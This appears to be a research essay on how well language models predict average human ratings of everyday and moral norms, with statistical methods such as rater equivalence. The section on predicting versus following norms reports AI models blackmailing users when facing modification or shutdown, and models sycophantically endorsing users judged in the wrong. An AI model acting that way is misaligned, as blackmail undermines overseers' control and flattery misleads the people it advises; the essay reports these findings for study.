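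If the averages are spread fairly evenly over their range, giving the same answer for every scenario would have an MAE of at most about 2.3. It would match the typical respondent's 1.6 only if the standard deviation of the averages were below 1.9. That seems low for scenarios that range from fighting to drinking water, but the published figures don't rule it out. In either case, a constant answer would have a much larger error than any of the four models, so it can't explain these results.

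The second baseline moves one person's ratings part of the way toward the grand mean, and it does much better. With a personal variance of about 4.1 and *B* between 3.4 and 7.3, its MAE is 1.1 to 1.3. On the fitted curve, that beats 80% to 93% of respondents, although the baseline uses no more knowledge of the scenarios than one ordinary person has.

Caution alone doesn't explain the models' accuracy, since their MAEs were about a third lower than the cautious respondent's would be. Their correlations are better evidence, because caution alone can't raise those. The squared correlation between a typical respondent's ratings and the averages should be somewhere between 0.45 and 0.7, depending on *B* and on how much of the personal variance is due to general leniency. The models' squared correlations ranged from 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.91 for GPT-5. It would take the average of about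 four respondents to match Claude Sonnet 4's MAE, and of six or seven to match GPT-4.5's.

Once we know GPT-4.5's MAE of 0.68 points and how widely people's ratings spread, we can calculate its rank, so the rank adds no information about the model. The MAE is informative because, to achieve it, the model had to place reading in class, belching in a lift and several hundred other acts near the right points on the scale.

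### Where the models went wrong

The table shows seven of the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5 missed by the most, with the other models' misses on them. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| | Average human rating | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
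| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | 1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Running at a football game | 4.55 | 3.22 | 1.14 | 3.30 | 1.97 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 2.84 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | 2.44 | 2.51 | −3.69 | 3.06 |

Sampling error from having too few raters can't explain misses this large. The largest standard error for any scenario was 0.53 points, and the smallest of GPT-4.5's ten largest misses was 2.44 points, more than four times as large.

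Strimling and colleagues offer explanations they call speculative. People probably took reading in church to mean reading hymns or scripture, while three of the models seem to have treated it as reading a novel. Films and books may show kissing in cinemas often, and more favorably than other moviegoers see it. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but at the movies it is the considerate way to talk.

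Unusually, Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at a few values, including 4.25 and 6.75, with no cluster between those two. For a scenario with an average rating of 5.5, either value would be off by about 1.25 points, however well the model judged the scenario. The researchers suggest that the model may represent appropriateness in discrete steps, though a habit of writing certain numbers would produce the same clusters.

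The models also tended to make similar errors. On GPT-4.5's ten worst scenarios, the other three models erred in the same direction as GPT-4.5 in 24 of 30 cases. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' signed errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

Most of this agreement probably comes from the models themselves, but part of it comes from the human ratings used to score them. If the forty people who rated a scenario happened to be stricter than Americans in general, every model that predicted the true population mean would seem to have overestimated. This sampling error adds about 0.10 to each model's squared error and to the covariance between any two models' errors. Removing it lowers the range of correlations to roughly 0.22 to 0.55. A lasting difference between the website's volunteers and other Americans would also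 raise the correlations, but the published figures don't allow a correction for that.

Correlated errors limit how much averaging can reduce error. The average of all four models' estimates should have an MAE of about 0.61, based on the published MAEs and correlations and assuming roughly bell-shaped errors centred near zero. GPT-4.5 alone scored 0.68. If the four models' errors were unrelated, their average would have an MAE of 0.39. Averaging any number of models whose errors were this correlated would not bring the MAE below about 0.54. Averaging four respondents would halve their MAE, from 1.6 to 0.8.

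### Asking people for the average

The models estimated the average while the respondents gave their own views, and no recalculation removes this mismatch. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge it, although they also write that their prompt presented the exact task given to the human participants.

To support their view that each respondent is in effect estimating a shared norm, they cite research on pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately reject a view that they wrongly believe most others hold. They point out that people in this situation are trying to infer what others think. But pluralistic ignorance can exist only if people's own opinions differ from their estimates of other people's opinions.

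The ratings also weaken the defence, at least for some scenarios. For the most divisive scenario, the standard error of 0.53 implies a standard deviation of about 3.4 if forty people rated it. Random picks from 0 to 9 would have a standard deviation of 2.9, so people's ratings must have clustered toward opposite ends of the scale. Either half of them badly misjudged a shared norm, or they had no norm in common. The smallest standard error, 0.04, implies that nearly everyone gave the same number, and for a scenario like that the two tasks are nearly equivalent.

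*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, compared 320 people with six language models on the same task, estimating the American averages for the 555 scenarios. The average person's estimates were much worse than the models'. People often gave extreme answers, as if the act were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked for a population average.

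This substantially supports the original comparison, because the models' advantage doesn't depend on people having answered a different question. However, the follow-up doesn't show that people in the 2023 survey were estimating the norm. The result would be the same if people rated an act by their own standards and then reused that rating when asked about everyone else.

Extreme answers produce large errors in this task. The average rating of drinking water at a job interview was 5.39. Someone who answers 9 because it seems obviously fine misses by 3.6 points, and someone who thinks it obviously rude and answers 0 misses by 5.4. A model told to estimate an average to two decimals seems to stay nearer the middle than people do, and part of its advantage probably comes from this caution rather than from better knowledge of manners.

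In the follow-up, averaging people's estimates made them much more accurate, because different people made different mistakes. This can work even when every estimate is bad. In the job-interview example, if 60% of people answer 9 and 40% answer 0, the average is 5.4, which is almost exactly right.

Averaging did not guarantee this improvement. The average of people's own ratings must approach the population mean, but the average of their estimates approaches what people generally believe about one another, which can be wrong. If most Americans thought others were stricter than they are, averaging more estimates would lead to a figure that was too low. The averaged estimates were much better than individual ones, which is evidence that people's beliefs about everyday norms are roughly right on the whole.

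Averaging reduced the models' errors only slightly. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues found that a model's errors were similar from run to run, and even across models. This fits the correlations in the 2025 results, where a fourfold average was only slightly better than the best model.

### Adding people to models

In the follow-up, groups that combined people with models gave substantially better estimates than people alone or models alone, because people and models made different mistakes.

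Suppose that a model's squared error against the population means is *M*, that a group of people has a squared error of *C*, and that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the combined estimate gives the model a weight of *w* and the people 1 − *w*, its expected squared error is

$$w^2 M + (1-w)^2 C$$

This error is smallest when *w* = *C*/(*M* + *C*). It then equals *MC*/(*M* + *C*), which is always less than both *M* and *C*.

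In the 2025 results, GPT-4.5's squared error was about 0.63 after removing the sampling error in the answer key. The table shows how much different partners should add to that error. All the figures are calculated from the published results and use people's own ratings, as in the 2023 survey, not their estimates of the average.

| GPT-4.5 combined with | Squared error, equal weights | Squared error, best weights |
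|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| One respondent | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| The average of five respondents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The average of ten respondents | 0.26 | 0.25 |

A simple average with Gemini 2.5 Pro would lower the squared error only to about 0.55. Adding five respondents lowers it far more, although each of them is much less accurate than Gemini. But adding a single respondent nearly doubles the squared error if her rating counts for half. The best weight for her rating is about 13%.

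Other work also shows the need for sensible weights. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) studied how people and models responded to news headlines chosen to bring out biases. In a short report of the results, they put the accuracy of individual people at 0.55, rising to 0.611 with majority voting. Models started higher, at 0.61, but voting raised their accuracy only to 0.652. Using only the models that scored best on a general knowledge test raised it to 0.654 and left their biases largely in place. Simple averages of people and models fell between the all-human and all-model groups. Groups that combined people with only the stronger models beat even strong groups of models.

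*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports a parallel experiment in medicine that combined doctors' diagnoses of written cases with those of five language models. The combined groups outperformed both doctors alone and models alone. Each added doctor helped less than the one before, as expected from a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Each case had a correct diagnosis that didn't depend on a vote, so the advantage of mixed groups is not just a result of using people's average opinion as the answer key.

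### The same task in 90 societies

Everything so far concerns the United States, which supplies much of the text that models learn from. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) extended the task to 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

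The scale ran from −2.5 to 2.5, and the models' MAEs, averaged over the societies, were between 0.68 and 0.93. The American figures were similar, but on a scale 9 points wide instead of 5. Rescaled to 9 points, the range becomes 1.2 to 1.7, and GPT-5's error is about 1.6, twice the 0.81 it had on the American scenarios. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different behaviours and situations and had different numbers of answer options. On average, all four models rated the scenarios as less acceptable than the respondents did.

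The models did worst at telling societies apart. Their estimates for a scenario varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did. For each scenario, the correlation across societies between the models' estimates and the survey averages was only 0.23 to 0.33 on average, so the estimates were often a poor guide to which societies were stricter. The models did considerably better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

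Asking the models in the local language helped a little. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire and gave different ratings, but none of the four models reproduced the difference when asked in either English or Arabic.

A model can therefore be near a country's average mostly because it reflects what nearly all countries have in common. Because people everywhere disapprove of shouting at a funeral, a model that predicts disapproval will be close to both the Danish and the Peruvian averages without any information about either country. When the researchers left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States.

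The answer key has weaknesses here too. The respondents were volunteers, and in the average society 70% were students, whose views might differ from those of people in general. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 about university students. Its answers correlated at 0.30 with students' ratings across societies, compared with 0.28 when they asked about people in general, so the mismatch doesn't seem to explain the models' poor results.

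GPT-5 had a larger MAE than GPT-4.5 in the American study despite its higher correlation, possibly because its ratings were too extreme. In the newer study, the models' ratings within each society varied more across scenarios than the survey averages did, with good behaviour rated too favourably and bad behaviour too harshly. If GPT-5 did the same on the American scenarios, its larger MAE would reflect poor use of the scale, which a simple rescaling could correct. Strimling and colleagues similarly describe GPT-5 as less well calibrated than GPT-4.5.

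Accurately predicting how people rate an act also doesn't guarantee accurately predicting what they would do about it. Világgazdaság's *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report, describes a study by Sunny Rai, Jinyi Kuang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and the World Bank. They asked people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, how others would react to 450 violations of social norms. All six models predicted disapproval, confrontation, gossip and shunning more often than people did. The gap was especially clear when people expected nobody to do anything. Because all the models erred in the same direction, averaging their predictions would not have corrected the error.

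### Predicting a norm and following it

A model that predicts ratings well could still behave badly. Häggström raises this objection to a blog post in which three of the study's authors discussed the early GPT-4.5 results. He praises them for warning readers not to treat the results as a solution to the problem of AI safety, but thinks their next sentence confuses a model's knowledge of norms with its tendency to follow them. The study measured only the knowledge. People break norms they know, and Häggström sees the same thing in experiments in which models facing modification or shutdown blackmailed their users. He thinks there is little doubt that those models knew blackmail is against social norms.

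He quotes a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of the dangers of AI. Candidates for office in imperial China had to write convincing essays on Confucian ethics. The examination selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, which didn't make them good Confucians. The comparison fits the norm study unusually well, because Strimling and colleagues explicitly told the models to estimate what other people would say. A model could score perfectly however it was inclined to act.

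Everyday advice is a milder case than blackmail. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, who tested eleven models, including GPT-5. They drew some of their material from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 of the posts used, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the writer's intentions and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

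These models may have been able to predict what the forum's readers would think and flattered the writer anyway, or they may have been unable to predict it. The second explanation is less likely for GPT-5, because its estimates of everyday norms were closer to the American averages than those of 550 out of 555 people, but hanging rubbish on a tree was not one of the 555 scenarios. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking each model to predict the readers' verdict on a post and then, in a fresh conversation, to advise the post's writer.

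## How many people's average a model is worth

GPT-4.5 was more accurate than all 555 respondents on everyday norms, but the average of six or seven respondents would have been about as accurate as the model. Six or seven is the model's rater equivalence, the number of randomly chosen people whose averaged ratings are as accurate as the model's. Rater equivalence doesn't depend on the length of the test, whereas a percentile rank can rise toward 100% simply because the test has more items.

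### From squared error to people

The average of *n* independent people has an expected squared error of *V*/*n* against the population mean, where *V* is the personal variance. If a model's MSE is *M*, the two errors are equal when the number of people is

$$k = \frac{V}{M}$$

Of the two invented models that rated the stolen lunch, the haircut and the wallet, one missed every average by 1.2 points, so its MSE is 1.44. With *V* at 2.93, it is worth the average of about two people. The other missed every average by half a point and is worth the average of nearly twelve. By MSE, the first model beats four of the five raters and the second beats all five, so their ranks are much closer together.

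The rank is even less informative on a long test. The invented system that was 10% closer to the averages than a typical person beat 99.9% of people on 500 items, but it is worth the average of only 1.2 people. If its error were 0.5 points instead of 1.8, it would be worth the average of 16 people, but its rank could rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

*k* also rises when people disagree more. A model off by one point on every item would be worth about 3.8 people on the sacrificial dilemmas that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used, because the personal variance there was about 3.8. With half that variance, the same model would be worth half as many people. A study that reports *k* should therefore report the MSE too.

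A model that gives every case the same answer can also have a respectable *k*. Its MSE is *B*, the variance between items, so it is worth *V*/*B* people, or between 1.6 and 1.8 for the mock jurors' outrage ratings. It does this well because its answer is near the middle of the averages, while the panel's average is compared without adjustment.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, introduced the term rater equivalence and warned about this problem: a poor method of combining people's answers makes the model look better than it is. They work with labels, and their preferred method predicts the next person's label from the labels seen so far. For ratings, a similar remedy is to move the panel's average part of the way toward the grand mean. With the best weight, a panel of *n* people has an expected squared error of *VB*/(*V* + *nB*). Setting this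 equal to *M* gives

$$k = \frac{V}{M} - \frac{V}{B}$$

The constant answer is now worth nobody, and one person whose ratings have the best adjustment is worth exactly one.

### From a correlation to people

Many studies publish a correlation but no MSE. The averages of *k* people's ratings differ between items partly because the population means differ (*B*) and partly because of leftover personal variance (*V*/*k*). The squared correlation between the panel's averages and the population means is the share that comes from *B*:

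$$r^2 = \frac{B}{B + V/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the single-rater reliability, *B*/(*B* + *V*). The expression on the right is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a measurement becomes when they add raters or test questions. Solving for *k* gives

$$k = \frac{r^2(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-r^2)}$$

Let ρ be the correlation between two people's ratings. A model that correlates with the population means at 0.95 predicts them about as well as the average of 22 people's ratings if ρ is 0.3, nine people's if it is 0.5, and four people's if it is 0.7. One person's ratings correlate with the population means at √ρ, which is 0.55 when ρ is 0.3 and 0.84 when it is 0.7, so the model improves on one person much more when ρ is low.

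If the same *k* people rate every item, their level differences shift all the averages equally and leave the correlation unchanged, so the reliability in the formula should exclude level differences. For the five invented raters, this raises ρ from 0.59 to 0.69.

When the correlation is high, rounding it can also change the estimated number of people substantially. At any given reliability, a correlation of 0.98 is equivalent to averaging about 50% more people than a correlation of 0.97.

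### Correcting for a small answer key

Both formulas use population means, but researchers have only sample means. Suppose Ana, Ben, Clara, Dov and Edith are a sample of five people rather than a whole population. Ben's rating of 8 for the haircut is 3 points from the sample average of 5, but that average includes his own rating. The other four people average 4.25, so he is 3.75 points from them.

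Leaving a person out of the key multiplies each of their distances from it by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of raters. Ben's MSE rises from 3.67 to 5.73. With forty raters, as in the everyday-norms study, the correction is too small to matter much. A researcher who scores a panel of three should leave all three out of the key.

The other correction is for noise in the sample means, which adds about *V*/*N* to the model's MSE. Subtracting it gives

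$$k = \frac{V}{M_{\text{observed}} - V/N}$$

If *V* is 4, the observed MSE is 1 and ten people rated each item, then 0.4 of that MSE is noise. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.6, so the model is worth 6.7 people rather than the 4 implied by the observed MSE. Without this correction, a model that predicted every population mean exactly would seem to be worth only *N* people. For a correlation, the equivalent correction is to divide *r*² by the reliability of the sample means, *N*ρ/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), before converting it. Neither correction is trustworthy when nearly all of the observed error is noise, because a small error in the noise estimate then changes *k* greatly.

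### Drawing panels from real ratings

With enough ratings, researchers can compare the model directly with actual panels instead of using formulas. Resnick and colleagues draw panels of one, two, three or more raters, score each panel against other raters, and plot the average score against panel size in what they call a power curve. The rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score. In their illustration, a single rater scores below the model and a panel of two scores slightly above it, so the rater equivalence is 1.96. Noise in the answer key affects both the panels and the model, so researchers don't need to subtract it.

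Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, used this method on judgments about advertising. They asked 36 people in China how well ten kinds of advertisement would fit at 31 places in chatbot replies, a total of 310 ratings per person. GPT-5's ratings correlated more strongly with the average of the other participants' ratings than 29 of the 36 people's did (a rank of 81%), but its rater equivalence was about two.

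GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of only 0.66 with the group average, the same as the average of two people's ratings. By the formula, this implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.28, so most of the variance in individual ratings was personal. Averaging more people's ratings came much closer to the group average, while averaging several models' ratings helped only modestly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models' errors are less independent than people's.

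Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, found similar numbers for GPT-4. Eight research assistants rated 30 statements from online political discussions on four qualities, such as whether the speaker introduced new ideas. GPT-4 matched the average of the other annotators better than individuals did. Pairs of people did better than GPT-4 on one quality, whether a statement gave examples to support its point, and groups of three did better on all four.

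In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) calls his version the "number needed to beat", the smallest panel whose average correlates significantly more strongly with previously published ratings than the model's ratings do. Trott recruited new participants to judge how concrete, positive or iconic English words are (an iconic word sounds like what it means), and how related two uses of a word are, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The table compares his counts with those the Spearman-Brown formula gives when applied to his published average correlations.

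| | Average individual's correlation | GPT-4's correlation | *k* from the formula | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Positivity | 0.55 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 11 |
| Iconicity | 0.37 | 0.60 | 3.5 | 5–8 |

GPT-4 ranked similarly among individuals on two measures, beating about 70% of them on concreteness and 80% on positivity. But it takes the average of 3 people to beat GPT-4 on concreteness and the average of 11 to beat it on positivity.

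The formula matches the first two counts, since 3 is the first whole number above 2.2. Its estimate for iconicity is too low, at least partly because the published averages use only about eleven ratings per word. The gap for positivity is harder to explain. The new participants may have differed as a group from the original raters, in which case averaging more of them would help less than the formula assumes.

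The count of 11 is also weak evidence. Trott drew at most 500 panels from each of 17 word lists, but the test for panels of 11 used only about 500 panels in total, so they probably came from very few lists. These panels also overlap heavily, and the significance test treats them as independent. When Trott used Pearson's correlation, which compares the ratings themselves, instead of Spearman's, which compares only their order, no panel of any size beat GPT-4 on positivity. On relatedness, the number fell from two to one.

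Rater equivalence also shows how much weight to give a model in a mixed panel. If a model is worth *k* people and its errors are unrelated to theirs, its best weight in a panel with *n* people is *k*/(*k* + *n*), so a model worth three people should get three votes. Trott tested two simpler rules, giving GPT-4 half the weight or counting it as one more participant. Giving it half the weight worked well in small panels but gave it too much influence in large ones, as the formula predicts.

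### Scoring against one person at a time

Resnick and colleagues object to using any combined answer key when a question has no right answer apart from people's judgments. They recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores. With squared error, this adds *V* to every model's score and so doesn't change the models' ranking, but with yes/no labels it can reverse the ranking.

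Suppose 90% of people consider one comment offensive, and 40% consider each of two others offensive. A program that always answers "offensive" agrees with a random person 57% of the time, and one that always answers "not offensive" agrees 43% of the time. If the majority's label counts as correct, the first program gets one comment right and the second gets two. The second program scores higher this way because majority labels leave out the size of each majority. 90% of people agree with the first program's one correct answer, while only 60% disagree with each of its two wrong ones.

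If an independent fact exists, such as a biopsy result, they recommend using that instead. They also prove that no panel size is always reliable when a correct answer exists but nobody can observe it, and every mistake is equally bad. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on opinion may be in that position.

Some researchers want only to know whether a model can replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They tried six models on ten datasets and concluded that models can sometimes replace people. Their test was designed for studies in which the same people annotate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to studies in which different people annotate different items. It compares all-human panels with panels in which a model replaces one person,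 and supports the replacement if agreement within the panel is not meaningfully worse. Models passed in about half of the experiments with real data.

Passing such a test is a modest achievement. The average squared difference between two random people's ratings of an item is 2*V*, and between a person's rating and the model's it is *V* + *M*. If agreement is measured this way, replacing a person with the model doesn't lower it as long as *M* is no larger than *V*, meaning *k* is at least one. A model worth 1.2 people and a model worth 20 would both pass.

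### What models are worth on moral scenarios

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate *k* for four models. Half of its 144 scenarios came from earlier studies. The other half were new versions that changed who was harmed or helped, how vulnerable that person was, or whether the act was intentional. The models and the 727 human participants all gave their own moral ratings, so this comparison avoids the mismatch between opinions and predictions of the average.

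People's ratings had an average standard deviation of 1.32 points on the original scenarios and 1.37 on the new ones. Squaring these gives a *V* of about 1.74 and 1.88. Both are slightly too low, because the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average. The last two columns of the table use these values.

| | Correlation, original | Correlation, new | MSE, original | MSE, new | *k*, original | *k*, new |
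|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.29 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Over all 144 scenarios, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.97 and an MSE of 1.00, which makes it as accurate as the average of 1.8 people's judgments. Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had an MSE of 0.57, which makes it as accurate as the average of 3.2 people's judgments.

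Noise in the human averages hardly affects these figures. Dillion and colleagues split their participants into random halves 1,000 times and found that the halves' mean ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. This implies that roughly 90 people rated each scenario and that noise adds only 0.02 to each model's MSE.

The researchers rightly point out that a significant gap between a model and people doesn't by itself mean that the model is badly off, because the average absolute gap between the halves was also significantly greater than zero in every split. But the models' gaps were larger than the gap between the halves. If the models' errors are roughly bell-shaped, Qwen-3-32B missed by about 0.6 points on average and GPT-5 by about 0.8.

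The models did much worse on another set of reworded scenarios, which Schröder and colleagues wrote in 2025. One described a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found these scenarios confusing, and Dillion and colleagues argue that this accounts for much of the models' poor performance. But confusion also increases the personal variance, which would raise *k* if the models' errors stayed the same. People's standard deviation rose from 1.30 to 1.66 points, raising *V* by about 60%. The models' average absolute error rose by 1.08 points. If it started near 0.8, as it did on the other original scenarios, their squared error more than tripled, and the models were on average worth less than one person. The confusing wording seems to have affected the models more than it affected people.

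### Why correlation and squared error rank models differently

GPT-5's correlations were as high as Qwen-3-32B's or higher, but its MSE was nearly twice as large. To see how this can happen, write *s* for the standard deviation of the human averages across scenarios and *t* for the standard deviation of the model's ratings. The MSE then splits into three parts:

$$M = (\text{difference in overall average})^2 + (t - rs)^2 + (1 - r^2)s^2$$

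The first part comes from general harshness or leniency, the second from using too much or too little of the scale, and the third from how the model places scenarios relative to one another. Correlation measures only the third part.

For GPT-5, the first part was almost zero. The paper's results don't include *s*, but 2 to 2.5 points is a reasonable assumption for scenarios that range from very bad to very good on a scale from −4 to 4. The third part would then be only 0.24 to 0.37 of the total of 1.00. The rest comes from the second part, probably because GPT-5's ratings were about a third more spread out than the human averages.

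Correlation is unaffected by this exaggeration, so it gives GPT-5 a much higher value. With the same assumption about *s*, a correlation of 0.97 is worth between five and seven people, compared with 1.8 by squared error. Allowing for rounding in the correlation widens that range to between four and nine. The higher figure applies if a researcher only wants to know which acts people consider worse, and the lower one applies if they need the ratings themselves, unless they first rescale the model's ratings using some human data.

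Ana is the extreme case among the invented raters. Her perfect correlation with the averages would make her worth infinitely many people, but her MSE of 4.00 makes her worth about 0.7 of a person.

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios after giving it 16 others as examples, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. If those scenarios had about the same personal variance as the original ones in the 2026 study, and their averages had a standard deviation of 2 to 2.5 points, GPT-3.5 was worth the average of about 2.6 to 4 people. A correlation can also be high despite a few large misses. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't. A miss of four points on one scenario would add only 0.03 to the MSE over all 464.

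The 2023 paper called its result "just one anecdote" and warned that a model can act as only a single participant, because it reduces many people's views to one. This is consistent with a *k* of 3 or 4, because a model's answer can be as close to the average as a small panel's without showing how the panel's members disagreed.

Exaggeration could also explain why Grizzard's study, summarized by Ohio State University, found clear gaps on 52 of 60 situations despite high correlations. The models also used very few different scores, but this probably mattered less, because rounding to whole numbers adds only about 0.08 to an MSE. With the personal variance of the 2026 scenarios, a model whose answers were the exact averages rounded to whole numbers would still be as accurate as the average of about 22 people.

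### Asking a model how much people disagree

Calculating *k* requires the personal variance, which researchers normally get from human ratings. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't supply it, because the variation between a model's runs is a different quantity and is usually much smaller. Dillion and colleagues tried asking a model for the spread directly. One prompt asked for the standard deviation of people's ratings, and another asked for the proportion of people who would choose each number from −4 to 4.

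They compared these estimates with 500 repeated answers per scenario. For each method, they measured what share of the responses would have to move to a different number to match the human distribution. For GPT-5, that share was 54% with repeated answers and 27% with estimated proportions. Direct estimates also did better than repeated answers on survey questions from 32 countries. Asking for proportions worked badly for Qwen-3-32B, which gave usable answers for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, but asking it for an average and a standard deviation worked better.

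Models' estimates of the spread are not yet good enough to replace human data. GPT-5's estimated standard deviations correlated at only 0.53 with the real ones, and the two older GPT models' at 0.32 and 0.35. GPT-5's confidence in a rating also had almost no relation to how far the rating was from the human average, and GPT-4o-mini tended to be farther off when it was more confident. Trott suggests first collecting a small number of human ratings on some of the items and using them to estimate how many people the model is worth on that task.

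## Errors that people share and averaging keeps

A model that performs as well as the average of a hundred people's judgments has almost none of their individual variance, but it may have all of their shared bias. Comparing the model with the population mean can't reveal that bias. Researchers need another standard to look for it, and their findings depend on which one they choose.

### Another population's average

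If Danes rate an act 3 on average and Peruvians rate it 5, each group has a squared bias of 4 against the other's average. This shows that the two countries differ, but calling either average a mistake requires a further argument.

Dillion and colleagues tested how well models predict such differences. Besides the moral scenarios, their 2026 study used 36 questions about family values from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys a representative sample of at least 1,000 adults per country. They asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to estimate the average answer to each question in each of 32 countries.

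| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the countries' averages | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| MSE, all countries | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| MSE, five best countries | 0.25–0.31 (United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden, Germany) | 0.15–0.24 (India, South Africa, United States, Switzerland, Italy) |
| MSE, five worst countries | 0.59–0.84 (Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece, Japan) | 0.47–0.64 (Philippines, France, Finland, Slovenia, Japan) |

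GPT-4.1 and Llama both did well in the United States and Italy and badly in France and Japan. Sweden was among GPT-4.1's best countries and Denmark among its worst, while India and South Africa were among Llama's best, so the results don't fit a simple divide between Western countries and others.

The prompts named the country, so these are errors in predicting 32 different averages. The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the error from giving one answer per question and scoring it against all 32 averages. The correlations and regression slopes for either model imply that the human averages had a variance of about 0.41 across all pairs of country and question, and about 0.23 across questions after pooling the countries. The difference, about 0.18, is the variance between countries on the same question.

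So a system that gave each question's pooled average for every country would have an MSE of about 0.18, all of it shared bias. Both models did worse, although they were given the country for each question. GPT-4.1 did no better than a constant answer, which would have an MSE of 0.41. Its correlation of 0.60 means that its answers partly tracked the averages, but they exaggerated the differences between them, as GPT-5's probably did on the moral scenarios.

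Dillion and colleagues also had Llama imitate 500 real respondents from each country, using details such as age, religion and education. The imitated answers averaged 2.64, compared with 2.86 for the real ones. When Llama estimated the countries' averages directly, its estimates averaged 2.83. Averaging 16,000 imitated people therefore left a bias that was mostly absent from Llama's direct estimates.

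### Answers that change with the wording

Researchers can sometimes detect a shared error without knowing the right answer. Suppose two wordings ask the same question, so that the correct rating *s* is the same for both, but a group averages *m*₁ with one wording and *m*₂ with the other. The average of its two squared biases is

$$\frac{(m_1 - s)^2 + (m_2 - s)^2}{2} = \left(\frac{m_1 + m_2}{2} - s\right)^2 + \left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{2}\right)^2$$

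The last term doesn't depend on *s*. If the means are 3 and 5, the squared bias averages at least 1 whatever the right answer is, and at least one mean is off by a point or more. When GPT-3.5 rated how much praise a company chairman deserved, its average rating was 7.0 or 1.2 depending on the order of the options, so at least one average was off by 2.9 or more.

In most surveys everyone sees the same wording, so any effect of the wording shifts all the ratings together. A larger sample then gives a more precise estimate of the shifted average. Giving each of two wordings to half the sample exposes the effect, and averaging the two halves cancels it if the wordings shift ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions.

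Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared these effects in people and models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes four studies. In one, 285 Americans and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. On the dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing. They also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. In a second study, with 474 new participants, people's answers stayed fairly stable across logically equivalent versions of a question, but the models' answers did not.

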